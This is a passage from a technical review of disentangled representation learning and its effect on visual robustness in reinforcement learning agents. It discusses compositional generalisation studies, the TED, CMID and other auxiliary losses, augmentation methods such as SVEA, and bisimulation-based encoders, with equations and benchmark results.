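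All the models passed the easiest test, but none passed the harder one, however disentangled their codes were. When they failed, entangled models tended to produce a blob in the right place, while more disentangled ones produced a similar shape that had appeared there in training. Even a decoder given the true factors failed to produce the missing combination.

A policy doesn't draw anything, so these failures would matter little for control if only the decoder were at fault. Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in Latent Space*, therefore examined the codes themselves. To get highly disentangled encoders, they gave a model two images and an instruction such as "shape". The model had to redraw the first image with the shape from the second. It did this by combining the two codes,

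$$z_{\text{out}} = z_1 \odot (1 - c) + z_2 \odot c,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the codes unit by unit and $c$ determines how much of each unit comes from the second image. Since only one factor changes at a time, this task rewards a code that keeps the factors apart. The models that the researchers examined in detail typically had disentanglement scores above 0.95.

The encoders failed too. They shifted the code for a square on the right towards the codes for combinations seen in training. The redrawn shape was usually in the correct position, but the square could become an ellipse. In 3D Shapes, the researchers left pill-shaped objects in colours such as blue and purple out of the training data. The models usually reproduced the colour but drew a different shape, such as a sphere. The shift in the codes was smaller in MPI3D, though codes for new combinations also varied more there.

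Montero and colleagues then removed the decoder and trained encoders to predict the true factor values, with one output per factor, so the task itself required disentanglement. The encoders still misplaced the combinations missing from training. Neither the decoder nor a failure to discover the factors can therefore fully explain the errors.

Montero and colleagues got a different result when they left out another kind of combination. They trained models on 3D Shapes without any images that paired certain warm floor colours with certain cold wall colours, and the models correctly identified and reconstructed the missing pairs. Floor colour and wall colour affect separate pixels, so an encoder can learn to infer each from its own part of the image. The researchers call this kind of combination non-interactive. They call shape and position an interactive combination because the two jointly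 determine the same pixels, so an encoder has to learn how they interact.

This distinction also fits Schott and colleagues' scores. Their new combinations in 3D Shapes involved colours and camera angle, and never separated an object's shape from its colour. In MPI3D, the new combinations paired positions along the arm's two axes, which together determine where the object appears. They offered a similar explanation, noting that a network can read most factors in 3D Shapes by looking at fixed places in the image.

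An agent should therefore find it relatively easy to handle a familiar object against a wall whose colour that object has not appeared with, and harder to handle a familiar shape in a colour that shape has never had. A change in lighting should also be hard, because it alters every object's pixels, but neither Bristol study tested lighting.

Changing the architecture didn't remove the difficulty. With one decoder that helps separate factors, a model correctly placed a circle in an unseen part of the image when only position varied, but it failed when the shape could also be either a triangle or a square. Two other models, one with separate units for discrete factors and one designed to represent more complex relations between factors, also failed on interactive combinations. These experiments show that an encoder with a high disentanglement score can still encode an image incorrectly. They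 provide less evidence about whether disentanglement helps somewhat, because the 2022 study did not compare its encoders with equally informative entangled ones.

### Correlated factors end up in shared units

Leaving out a combination is an extreme form of correlation. In ordinary image collections, some combinations are only rare, but even that is enough to change what an autoencoder learns.

Suppose that wall colour $w$ and object colour $h$ are jointly normal, with equal variances and a correlation of 0.9. The disentangled code $(w, h)$ then has dependent units, with a total correlation of $-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1 - 0.9^2)$, or 0.83 nats. The entangled code $(w+h,\ w-h)$ has independent units and a total correlation of 0, so a penalty on dependence favours it over the disentangled code.

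Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, proved more generally that a VAE must have an entangled code to perfectly match the distribution of images with correlated factors. A VAE's reference distribution keeps the units independent, so a model with a disentangled code would assign too much probability to combinations of factor values that rarely or never occur.

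Their experiments covered 4,260 models. In each dataset, they linked two factors by drawing their values $u$ and $v$ from

$$p(u, v) \propto e^{-(u - kv)^2 / (2\sigma^2)},$$

where $k$ matches the factors' ranges and a smaller $\sigma$ makes the correlation stronger. With object size and camera angle linked in 3D Shapes, large objects appeared mostly at large angles. The models often encoded this pair in two shared units. One followed the main trend, changing size and angle together, and the other encoded departures from it, much like the sum and difference in the colour example.

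The researchers used an entanglement score to measure how hard it was to separate the pair. The average score over 180 models trained with six methods rose from 0.08 without correlation to 0.13 at $\sigma = 0.7$, 0.26 at 0.4 and 0.38 at 0.2. The median for the other pairs stayed at about 0.09. The score rose less in the other datasets, from 0.11 to 0.17 in dSprites and from 0.16 to 0.20 in MPI3D.

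A small number of labels greatly reduced the entanglement. The researchers fitted a linear regression to predict size and angle from the two shared units, then replaced the units with the predictions. With 100 labelled images, about 0.02% of the dataset, the entanglement score fell from 0.38 to 0.17. With 10,000 labels, it fell to 0.15. The linear method can fail if the correlated factors are spread over more than two units, or if a factor has no natural order, in which case a nonlinear predictor may do better.

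The models were much better disentangled, often perfectly, when they trained on unlabeled pairs of images that differed in one factor, even though the pairs followed the correlation. A slight change in size at a fixed angle is enough to show that size can vary separately from angle.

The shared units also did less harm than one might expect from the entanglement score. Träuble and colleagues took a model trained under the strongest correlation and tested it on combinations that had practically zero probability in training, such as a large object at a small camera angle. The codes of the training images formed a slanted grid, and the codes of the new images extended it in the expected directions. The decoder also reconstructed the new images correctly. This case is easier than a square in a new position, perhaps because camera angle also changes the view of the room, so an encoder can infer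 the angle from the room alone.

A slanted grid is an additive code, so compositional theory gives no reason to expect it to transfer worse than an upright one. A policy network can also apply the linear repair in its first layer. But to learn the right weights, it needs training scenes that break the correlation, as in the fruit example, and separating the units doesn't provide those scenes.

### Perfect factors and a network that still fails

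The decoder in the first Bristol study failed even with the true factors as its input. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, worked out why, using a task simple enough to inspect layer by layer. A network receives two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, through separate input neurons and draws one blurred spot at that point in an $N \times N$ image. The researchers left all the pairs inside a square region out of training, but every value of $x$ and every value of $y$ still occurred in other pairs.

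When asked for a spot inside the square, the network drew several spots in the wrong places. Each was at a position from training that shared either the $x$ or the $y$ of the requested point. If $D$ is the network and bars mark averages of the input codes over the training examples, its output was approximately

$$D(x, y) \approx D(x, \bar{y}) + D(\bar{x}, y).$$

The network had memorised its training images and was superimposing those that matched in one coordinate. A single spot requires both coordinates to match, because each pixel's brightness is the product of a horizontal curve centred on $x$ and a vertical curve centred on $y$. A sum of memorised images can't reproduce that product.

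To find where the factors became mixed, Liang and colleagues measured how the neurons in each layer respond to small changes in $x$ and $y$. Let $J$ be the matrix of these responses and $g = J^\top J$. Their factorisation score is

$$1 - \frac{|g_{xy}|}{|g_{xx}| + |g_{yy}|}.$$

The score is 1 when a change in $x$ and a change in $y$ move a layer's activity at right angles, and 0.5 when they move it equally far along the same line. It fell gradually from layer to layer. The network has to expand a few coordinates into a whole image while fitting training data that omits one region, which distorts the separation of $x$ and $y$ it started with. The distortion was especially visible in the omitted region.

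Two remedies worked, both by making the network represent each coordinate separately in the image. The first changes the architecture so that every value of $x$ and every value of $y$ has its own $N \times N$ pattern, and adds a penalty to keep these patterns simple. With the penalty, the patterns became stripes, one set for $x$ and another for $y$, which later layers could combine at new intersections. Without it, the same architecture had the lowest error on familiar positions but the highest on new ones.

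The second remedy adds images of single stripes to the training data, each showing one coordinate without the other. A network trained only on stripes drew a cross at a new pair of coordinates, which is still the sum of two stripes. When the training data also included some spots from outside the missing region, the network drew a spot where the stripes intersect.

Including stripes also greatly reduced the amount of training data needed. The number of images a network needed to place 90% of its outputs correctly grew roughly as $N^3$ when it was trained only on spots, but in proportion to $N$ when stripes were included. Doubling the width of the image therefore multiplies the number needed by about eight with spots alone and by two with stripes included.

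Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this is a toy problem, and a policy doesn't have to expand its code into an image. Schott and colleagues' small network, which received the true factors and only had to report them, did well on every split. Most policies fall between these cases. Moving a finger towards a cube depends fairly simply on the cube's coordinates. Picking up oranges only in blue rooms depends on the combination of fruit and room colour, just as the spot depends on a combination of factors, and a policy network could memorise the training combinations even if its encoder were perfect.

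### From reading a scene to acting in it

An average over all factors can understate how useful an encoder is for a particular task. A finger that only has to reach an object needs little more than the object's position, as the test with the sphere showed. But an agent that must collect pills and avoid spheres will fail if the representation doesn't distinguish the two shapes.

The required precision also differs. An error of 1.1 cm along each axis is tolerable when coming within 5 cm counts as good performance, but it may be too much for turning a small cube to a given angle. Tests on single images also ignore feedback. An agent gets a new image at every step, which lets it recover from errors that vary between images but not from constant ones. If the encoder places every yellow cube 3 cm too far to the left, the finger will keep heading for the wrong spot.

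Even when factors can be read accurately from an encoder's output, the policy may not be robust, because a policy trained on reward may still depend on wall colour. A policy's actions also determine which images come next, so one wrong move can bring the camera or the arm into a position that was rare in training, where the encoder is less accurate. A fixed set of test images doesn't include such sequences.

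## Adding a disentangling loss while the policy learns

DARLA and the robot-finger agents used encoders that were fully trained before the policy started learning. Researchers can also train an encoder to separate factors while the policy learns, by adding an auxiliary loss to the reward-based loss. They can then run the same algorithm with and without the auxiliary loss, which makes its effect easier to isolate. The encoder can also learn from the order of the frames and the agent's actions, so the impossibility proof for images alone doesn't apply.

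### TED: recognising consecutive observations

TED (temporal disentanglement), the method of Dunion and colleagues, trains a classifier to tell whether one observation directly followed another. For each observation in a batch of past experience, it forms three pairs:

1. **A true pair** joins the observation to the one that came next.
2. **A false pair from another episode** joins it to an observation from a different run of the task. Colours are fixed within an episode but vary between episodes, so a mismatch in colour can give this pair away.
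3. **A false pair from the same episode** joins it to an observation from some other moment of the same run. The colours now match, so the classifier has to rely on things that move, such as the agent's position.

The classifier gives each pair the score

$$y = c + \sum_i \Big( \big|k_1^i z^i + k_2^i \tilde{z}^i + b^i\big| - \big(\bar{k}^i z^i + \bar{b}^i\big)^2 \Big),$$

where $z^i$ is unit $i$ in the code of the first observation and $\tilde{z}^i$ is the same unit in the second. The classifier learns all the other quantities, and a high score means "consecutive".

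Each term in the sum depends only on one unit's values at two moments. Suppose one unit is +1 for a blue background and −1 for a red one. With $k_1 = k_2 = 1$, $c = -1$ and the other parameters at 0, a pair with matching backgrounds scores $2 - 1 = +1$ and a mismatched pair scores $0 - 1 = -1$. If the background colour were mixed with the agent's position in every unit, no single unit would reveal the mismatch so clearly. The classifier's loss also trains the encoder, pushing the encoder towards units that are meaningful on their own.

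TED needs no decoder, so it avoids the β-VAE's bias towards factors that change many pixels. However, it isn't guaranteed to separate the factors. Existing proofs assume either that every factor keeps the same statistics over time or that every factor's statistics change. An agent's experience contains both kinds of factor, because episode colours always come from the same distribution while the agent's own movements change as it learns.

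### New colours and new levels

Dunion and colleagues added TED to RAD (soft actor-critic trained on randomly shifted images), SVEA (soft actor-critic trained on a mixture of original and augmented images), and PPO without augmentation. They tested RAD and SVEA on a simulated Panda robot arm that must reach a goal, and on DeepMind Control Suite tasks such as swinging up a pole on a moving cart. The agents first trained with colours from a small region around the originals, then continued training with an equally large set of colours that neither the encoder nor the policy had seen.

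The return at the moment of the switch measures zero-shot transfer, and the curve after it measures how quickly the agent adapts. TED improved on the base algorithm in every task. In many tasks, the agent with TED kept its performance through the switch. In others, its return dropped but recovered faster than with the other methods, some of which never recovered. The results are learning curves averaged over five seeds, with no separate numbers for the return at the switch, so the size of the zero-shot gain is hard to state.

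Dunion and colleagues suggest that the return can drop even when the code has a separate place for colour, because the policy may still put some weight on the colour units. As in the fruit example, this leftover weight does no harm until an unfamiliar colour appears. When training resumes on the new colours, the weight reduces reward, and a small correction to the policy removes it. A disentangled code could therefore speed up recovery without making the original policy robust, but this wouldn't help a robot that can't train after it is deployed.

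Other agents trained on both sets of colours from the start. RAD with TED often earned more reward than these agents, and SVEA with TED earned about the same. Training on both sets isn't always better, since the larger range of colours can make the task harder to learn.

The PPO tests used CoinRun and Jumper, two Procgen games with procedurally generated levels. Agents trained on 100 levels and then moved to 100 new ones. PPO with TED recovered faster in both games and reached higher performance than PPO alone. Dunion and colleagues note better performance immediately after the switch only in Jumper. New levels also differ in layout and obstacles, so these results are weaker evidence of robustness to visual changes than the colour tests.

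### Higher scores, but not always more robust agents

TED's effect on the code is measurable in the colour tests. The score used here comes from pairs of observations that share the value of one factor and otherwise differ at random. For each unit, the researchers add up the absolute differences over 32 such pairs, and a linear classifier guesses from these sums which factor the pairs shared. Its accuracy is the disentanglement score, which they calculated before the switch:

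| Task and base algorithm | Base | Base with TED | Base trained on both colour sets | CURL | DrQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, RAD | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Finger spin, RAD | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Panda reach, RAD | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Cartpole, SVEA | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Walker, SVEA | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Panda reach, SVEA | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

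CURL uses an auxiliary loss that makes the codes of two altered copies of an image similar, and DrQ averages its value estimates over shifted images, but neither is designed to separate factors of variation.

Adding TED raised the score in every row, but across methods, agents with higher scores were not reliably more robust. On Cartpole with the SVEA-sized encoder, CURL scored 0.92 and DrQ 0.86, while SVEA with TED scored 0.64 yet coped better with new colours. The SVEA agents trained on both colour sets did about as well as those with TED, despite lower scores in all three tasks. They had already seen the test colours, so they had less need for a code that isolates colour.

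A code can also get a high score without being disentangled. Take the code $(2w+h,\ 2w-h)$, where $w$ and $h$ vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Both units mix the two factors. If a set of pairs shares $w$, both units differ by $|\Delta h|$. If it shares $h$, both differ by $2|\Delta w|$, which is twice as large on average. When these differences are summed over 32 pairs, the two cases hardly overlap, so a linear classifier would identify the shared factor more than 99% of the time. It can do so because the two factors change the code by different amounts.

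### When colour predicts the body

In TED's colour tests, colour was unrelated to the right action. Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2023) made it a misleading clue in *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. At the start of each episode, the agent received one of two bodies, A or B, with equal probability. The bodies differed in details such as the length of the pole, and each had to be controlled differently. Body A was blue in 95% of its episodes and green in the rest, and body B was the reverse. A policy that identified the body by colour alone would therefore be right 95% of the time.

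Methods that push the units of a code to be independent discourage the correct code here, as they did in the VAEs trained on correlated images. The correct code represents body and colour in separate units, but body and colour are correlated. Their mutual information, which measures how much one reveals about the other, is 0.71 bits out of a possible 1. A loss on mutual information between units therefore penalises the correct code.

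The proposed remedy, CMID, penalises conditional mutual information instead:

$$I(X; Y \mid Z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(x, y \mid z)}{p(x \mid z)\, p(y \mid z)}\right].$$

This is how much $Y$ reveals about $X$ when $Z$ is already known. For each unit, CMID takes $X$ to be the unit's current value, $Y$ the rest of the code, and $Z$ the unit's previous value together with the agent's previous action. The body never changes during an episode, so a body unit's previous value already gives its current value, and colour adds no further information. The 0.71 bits become 0, and the loss no longer penalises the correct code. $Z$ has to include the action because a single push can both move the cart and tilt the pole, which would otherwise link two units that should stay separate.

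Strictly, $Z$ should contain the unit's whole history and all past actions. Dunion and colleagues use only the latest step, because agents learned more slowly when $Z$ included two or three steps.

Conditional mutual information is hard to calculate directly, so CMID estimates it with a second network, the discriminator:

1. Take a real code, together with one unit's previous value and the previous action.
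2. Look in the same batch for the five moments at which that unit's previous value and the previous action were most similar.
3. Make a fake code by keeping the chosen unit and taking all the other units from one of those moments.
4. Train the discriminator to tell real codes from fake ones, and train the encoder to make that impossible.

If the discriminator does no better than chance, the other units contain no additional information about the chosen one. Repeating this for every unit adds 67% to the running time.

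However, the loss does not penalise every entangled code. Suppose one unit encodes body plus colour and another encodes body minus colour. Both units are entangled, but they stay constant throughout an episode, so their previous values determine their current values and the conditional mutual information is 0, as it is for the right code. The loss can separate colour from something that moves, such as the angle of the pole, because two units that both contain the angle help to predict each other's changes. But body and colour were both fixed for the episode in these tests, so the loss alone does not push the encoder to separate them.

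### Returns after the correlation changes

After training, the researchers either reversed the correlation, so that body A was usually green, or removed it. The table gives average returns with no further training, over five seeds:

| Task | Reversed: SVEA | Reversed: with TED | Reversed: with CMID | Removed: SVEA | Removed: with TED | Removed: with CMID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 233 | 577 | 746 | 372 | 667 | 879 |
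| Walker | 461 | 543 | 794 | 652 | 561 | 815 |
| Finger spin | 634 | 755 | 940 | 680 | 821 | 953 |
| Hopper | 686 | 624 | 826 | 527 | 643 | 816 |

CMID has the highest average in all eight comparisons, ahead of SVEA, CURL and DrQ. Dunion and colleagues report an average gain over SVEA of 77%, the mean of the eight percentage gains. The mean is about 90% when the correlation is reversed and 64% when it is removed. Cartpole's gains of 220% and 137% account for much of the average, and the median gain is about 52%.

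Although TED's theory assumes independent factors, it beat plain SVEA in six of the eight comparisons, with a mean gain of about 35%. TED's results varied a lot between seeds, with standard errors as high as 171, so any single comparison with it is weak evidence. CMID's returns were 24 to 46% higher than TED's under the reversed correlation.

Part of CMID's lead existed before the correlation changed, because its agents also earned more in training. We can estimate the training returns from the test returns. Reversing the correlation swaps the frequencies of the common and rare combinations, and removing it makes them equal, so the expected return without correlation is halfway between the training return and the reversed one. On Walker, this puts the training return at about 840 for both agents. SVEA then fell to 461 and CMID only to 794, so CMID was more robust there. On Finger spin, the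 estimated training returns are 726 for SVEA and 967 for CMID, so most of the later gap between 634 and 940 already existed in training. On Cartpole, the gap came partly from training and partly from robustness. For Hopper, the estimate is useless because SVEA did better with the correlation reversed than with it removed, presumably by chance.

Every combination of body and colour in these tests had also appeared in training. Green A-bodies and blue B-bodies made up 5% of training episodes, so the agents had some evidence that colour was an unreliable guide to body type. CMID kept most of its advantage as the correlation between colour and body type grew stronger, though its performance declined at 99%.

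A further test on Cartpole did use new values. The researchers recoloured the bodies in 216 evenly spaced colours and ran the trained agents without further training:

| | SVEA | SVEA with CMID |
|---|---|---|
| Worst colour | 166 | 379 |
| Average | 220 | 692 |
| Best colour | 589 | 834 |

SVEA's average score is 37% of its best and CMID's is 83%, so the CMID agent's performance depends much less on which colour it gets. This is the study's strongest result for robustness to appearance, but it covers only one task, the one SVEA had learned least well.

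The researchers give no score for how well CMID disentangles the code, arguing that existing metrics assume independent factors. They could have avoided this problem by generating test images in which the factors vary independently, as they did for TED. Instead they show saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influence each unit. In these maps, SVEA's units respond to many parts of the image, while CMID has units that focus on the length of the pole. Dunion and Albrecht (2024) used the same kind of map in *Multi-view Disentanglement for Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Cameras*, but cautioned that such methods can be no better than random guessing for working out how a model behaves. The introductory post *Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* lists a metric for correlated factors among the field's open problems.

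### Separating by camera and by action

Two later methods divide the code along different lines. Neither paper tests a change in colour or lighting.

Dunion and Albrecht's method, MVD, is for robots that train with several cameras and may later have only one. For each camera image, one encoder produces a shared code and another produces a private code. The loss pulls together the shared codes of different cameras at the same moment. It pushes apart shared codes from different moments, and also pushes shared codes away from private ones. The policy receives a shared and a private code from randomly chosen cameras, so it can't learn to depend on having all of them.

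*Multi-View Disentanglement for Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Cameras* tests MVD on two Panda tasks with three cameras and four Meta-World manipulation tasks with two. On many of these tasks, the agent succeeded with any one of its training cameras, even fixed cameras from which an agent trained on that view alone learned nothing useful. The encoder had seen every test view during training, so these results show robustness to losing cameras but don't test robustness to a new appearance.

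In ablations, the researchers removed one part of the method at a time. Choosing cameras at random without the extra loss helped on the easier Panda reaching task, though much less than full MVD, and failed on a Meta-World football task, so varied input alone was not enough. Removing the part of the loss that pushes shared and private codes apart, which explicitly disentangles them, hurt much less than removing the part that pushes different moments apart. Dunion and Albrecht suggest that other parts of the loss may already separate the two codes indirectly. Another possible explanation is that the agent mainly needed a shared code that distinguishes one moment from another.

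Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2025), in *From Pixels to Factors*, separate factors by what the agent's actions control. They give the example of a lamp with one switch for power and another for the colour of the light. Pressing a switch and comparing the result with doing nothing shows which property it controls. If action $a$ affects only factor $j$, then from any given starting point

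$$\frac{P_a(x')}{P_0(x')} = \frac{P_a(s'_j)}{P_0(s'_j)},$$

where $P_a$ is the probability of the next image $x'$, or of the factor's next value $s'_j$, after action $a$, and $P_0$ is the same probability after doing nothing. All the factors that the action leaves alone cancel out. Their method, ACF, trains classifiers to estimate this ratio from pairs of images.

ACF recovered controllable factors better than competing methods in three small grid worlds, as measured by how well each unit predicts each factor. In the hardest, where the agent must fetch a key and open a door, the average $R^2$ was 0.57 between a unit and its own factor, and 0.25 between that unit and the other factor it predicted best. Without the ratio loss, these figures were 0.51 and 0.24, a difference no larger than the variation between seeds. No policy was trained on the codes, so the experiment shows only that ACF can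 recover factors.

ACF had trouble with the position of the door, which the agent can't change. This limitation matters for visual robustness. Agents usually can't control wall colour or lighting either, so the method doesn't ensure that these factors get their own units.

### Could a different extra loss have done the same?

Agents with TED or CMID used the same augmentation as the base agents they were compared with, so augmentation alone doesn't explain the gap. Augmentation may still be needed for the gains, since only the Procgen tests didn't use it. The weight on TED's loss depended heavily on the base algorithm. For Cartpole, it was 100 with RAD and 0.5 with SVEA.

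Adding a loss does not guarantee improvement. In *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2022) compared many auxiliary losses, such as reconstructing the image or predicting the next state. With the same data and augmentation, none gave a meaningful improvement over augmentation alone, and neither did combinations found by an automated search. They measured how well agents learn rather than how well agents cope with new colours, and none of their losses was designed to separate factors. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that TED and CMID work only because any extra loss would.

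However, a loss can help without teaching the encoder anything about the scene. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, found that as agents train, their networks can lose the ability to learn new things. Their remedy, InFeR, adds ten extra outputs to the network and trains them to reproduce scaled-up versions of the values they had when the network was still random. These values don't identify which factors produced the image, but InFeR improved the average result of Rainbow, a strong DQN variant, over 57 Atari games. The gains were largest where Rainbow was far below human level. Feeding random features directly to the final layer didn't help, so the benefit came from regularising the whole network.

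Lyle and colleagues' finding could offer another explanation for TED's recovery curves, although they didn't change the games' appearance. An agent that never recovers on new colours may have lost its ability to learn, whether or not its representation is disentangled. An extra training loss that preserves this ability would speed up recovery even if it didn't disentangle the representation.

In one of TED's ablations, Dunion and colleagues replaced the unit-by-unit classifier with a linear one on Cartpole. The agent generalised less well than with full TED but better than with RAD alone. If the linear classifier adds up weighted units from both codes, it can't check whether two observations match. In the background example, true pairs are (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), while mismatched pairs are (+1, −1) and (−1, +1). Any weighted sum has the same average over the true pairs as over the mismatched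 ones. Such a classifier can learn almost nothing about time, so a gain from it looks more like regularisation than disentanglement. The further gain from the full classifier could be due to disentanglement, or just to a loss that the encoder can learn from.

The best control experiment for CMID uses a similar method that penalises ordinary rather than conditional mutual information. This version did worse than CMID on Cartpole, both in training and after the reversal, so the form of the loss matters. But it penalises the correct code, so beating it doesn't show that CMID would beat a neutral regulariser. CMID also encodes each frame separately and stacks the codes, whereas SVEA encodes a stack of frames, and the paper doesn't report how much this difference contributes to its results.

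Large gains in robustness are possible without disentangling. *Normalization Enhances Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that, in the driving simulator CARLA, adding two normalisation techniques to DrQ-v2, a successor to DrQ, raised performance in the test conditions from 14% of the training level to 97%. One of the techniques, CrossNorm, swaps the mean and spread of internal features between images, which amounts to augmentation inside the network.

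Recent work still changes several things at once. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) splits the code into a task-relevant part and an irrelevant part, and gives the policy only the relevant part. That part has to stay the same when augmentation alters the image, and has to predict its own next value from the agent's action. It must also reproduce the original image's full code when combined with that image's irrelevant part. Wang and colleagues report the best generalisation to date on Control Suite and robotic manipulation tasks, but they also introduce a new mix of two augmentations, which they say improves generalisation significantly by itself. Their split also doesn't put separate factors in separate units.

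A more decisive experiment would be to add an InFeR-style loss to SVEA, tune its weight as carefully as CMID's, and test both agents under the same colour changes. The rotation test suggested earlier for DARLA would also work on a frozen CMID encoder. Neither the TED paper nor the CMID paper includes a test of this kind.

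## Comparisons with image augmentation and with discarding irrelevant detail

A disentangled representation keeps colour in its own unit and leaves the policy to ignore that unit. Two other approaches aim to make the agent respond the same way whatever the colour. Image augmentation trains the agent on altered images, while the other approach tries to remove colour from the representation. On shared benchmarks, the strongest methods of 2026 mostly rely on augmentation, and none gives each factor its own unit. The best result for disentanglement comes from Batra and Sukhatme's agent, ALDA, which performs nearly as well as a good augmentation method without altering any images. But ALDA also has other features that could explain its robustness.

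### Two benchmarks

Both benchmarks change the appearance of the DeepMind Control Suite, in which agents control simple simulated bodies such as a pole on a cart or a two-legged walker. The physics and the rewards stay the same.

*Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (2020) introduced the DMControl-GB benchmark. Agents train in one fixed environment and are then tested in new ones. In the "color hard" test, the background, the floor and the agent's body take random colours. The "video" tests replace the background with natural videos.

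The second benchmark, *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021), varies object colours, camera position and background, each on an adjustable scale. At a colour scale of 0.2, for example, a colour channel normally set to 0.5 can start an episode anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7. The changes can stay fixed for an episode or continue from frame to frame.

Stone and colleagues trained agents without distractions, then tested them with distractions of increasing scale. The best methods lost half their score when colour distractions reached a scale of 0.6 or camera distractions reached 0.2. Backgrounds did the most damage, since blending in less than 10% of a video image halved the score. Combining distractions lowered scores more than their separate effects suggest, so two distractions that each halve the score leave less than a quarter of it together.

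Training with distractions helped most with background changes, less with camera changes, and hardly at all with colour changes. More training videos improved scores on unseen backgrounds only up to a point.

If an agent was trained in one fixed environment, the shifts in both benchmarks are new to its encoder and its policy, unless augmentation produced similar shifts during training.

### Training on altered images

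SVEA, the augmentation method that served as a base for TED and CMID, comes from Hansen, Su and Wang (2021), in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*. It changes how an agent learns its value function $Q(s, a)$, the estimated future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. The agent learns this function by moving each estimate towards a target calculated from the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$:

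$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\text{target}}(s', a').$$

Earlier methods altered the images of both the current and next states, which makes the target unstable. Suppose the reward is 1, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the next state's value is 50, so the target should be 50.5. If the network estimates that value as 40 under one alteration and 60 under another, the target for the same event will be 40.6 in the first case and 60.4 in the second. A network trained only on altered images may also fail to learn accurate values even for the original ones.

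SVEA calculates the target from the original image of the next state and alters only the current one. With $\tau(s)$ as the altered copy, its loss has the form

$$\mathcal{L} = c_1\,[Q(s, a) - y]^2 + c_2\,[Q(\tau(s), a) - y]^2,$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ set the balance between the two copies. In the example, the network has to give 50.5 for the original and for the recoloured copy. The policy itself learns only from original images, but it uses the same encoder as the value function and so benefits from the encoder's tolerance of colour.

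This loss doesn't reward separate units. A code can satisfy it by dropping colour, or by mixing colour into several units if the effects cancel out in $Q$.

Augmentation works better the more closely the altered images resemble those in the test. Wang and colleagues report SVEA's scores with two common kinds of augmentation. Random convolution passes the image through a filter with random weights, which changes colours and textures but keeps shapes. Random overlay blends the image with an unrelated photograph. Averaged over five tasks, SVEA scores 895 out of a possible 1,000 on color hard with convolution and 889 with overlay. On the easier video test, it scores 687 with convolution and 848 with overlay.

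Batra and Sukhatme therefore question whether such agents generalise to anything new. If the robot is recoloured in both training and testing, the agent may succeed only because it has seen enough similar images. This matters for judging how an agent would handle an unforeseen change, but less to someone who knows which changes to expect and can easily generate them.

### Discarding what the task doesn't need

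Methods that learn invariant representations try to remove irrelevant factors from the code. Many of them use bisimulation, a definition of when two states are equivalent for the agent's purposes. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to next states that are themselves bisimilar. Wang and colleagues give a graded version, which measures how far apart two states are:

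$$d(s_1, s_2) = \max_a \Big( |r(s_1, a) - r(s_2, a)| + \gamma\, W\big(P(\cdot \mid s_1, a),\, P(\cdot \mid s_2, a)\big) \Big).$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of next states, and $W$ measures the difference between two such distributions, using $d$ as the distance between individual states. The best achievable future rewards from two states differ by at most $d$.

In the fruit example, suppose picking up an orange earns +1, picking up an apple earns −1, and the episode then ends. An orange in a blue room and an orange in a red room are at distance 0, so an ideal encoder gives them the same code. An orange and an apple are at least 2 apart, so the encoder has to distinguish them.

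But the encoder can learn this only if the room colour varies independently of the fruit during training. If oranges appear only in blue rooms and apples only in red ones, a code that records just the room colour also predicts every reward. If the colour never changes in training, bisimulation does not determine how the encoder will respond to a new colour.

*Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of this kind, VIBES. It trains an encoder to produce a code that predicts the reward and the next code, without reconstructing the image. A second network also predicts the next code, but from the whole history of images. If this network predicts better, the encoder has dropped useful information, and the training loss pushes it to keep that information. Fixed noise limits how much the code can hold. Only this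 limit pushes the encoder to drop irrelevant detail, because a code that kept the entire history would also satisfy the definition of bisimulation.

On the Distracting Control Suite, VIBES averaged 701 over six tasks, compared with 417 for a version that reconstructs images and 68 for DBC, an earlier bisimulation method. The agents were tested on new background videos but had trained with distractions, so their scores aren't comparable with those of agents trained in a fixed environment. The gap between VIBES and DBC shows how much the results depend on the way a method approximates bisimulation.

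VIBES also discarded most of the background when a robot arm had to lift a cube in front of 88 indoor scenes. For each image, Freed and colleagues found the five images from other episodes with the closest codes. Only 8% of these showed the same scene, compared with 41% for DreamerV3, an agent whose learned model reconstructs images. If the code contained no information about the scene, the figure would be about 1%. Yet a DreamerV3 agent with three times as many parameters earned about as much reward as VIBES, so keeping the background in the code needn't prevent good performance when the scenes come from the same pool as in training.

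Discarding detail is a problem if the task changes. Batra and Sukhatme give the example of a robot that first stacks a blue cube and later a red one. An encoder that dropped colour during an earlier task would have to learn it again, a limitation that Freed and colleagues acknowledge. A disentangled code would still contain the colour, which is a good reason to prefer disentanglement for agents with many tasks. However, the ALDA experiments don't include a second task.

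### How ALDA handles unfamiliar values

ALDA (Associative Latent DisentAnglement) learns its encoder and policy at the same time. According to Batra and Sukhatme, training a β-VAE alongside the policy was unstable and lowered performance in earlier work on SAC+AE (soft actor-critic with an autoencoder), so SAC+AE switched to an autoencoder without random noise and with milder constraints. The β-VAE may have caused these problems because its noise gives the value function different inputs for the same image. DARLA had avoided them by training its encoder before its policy.

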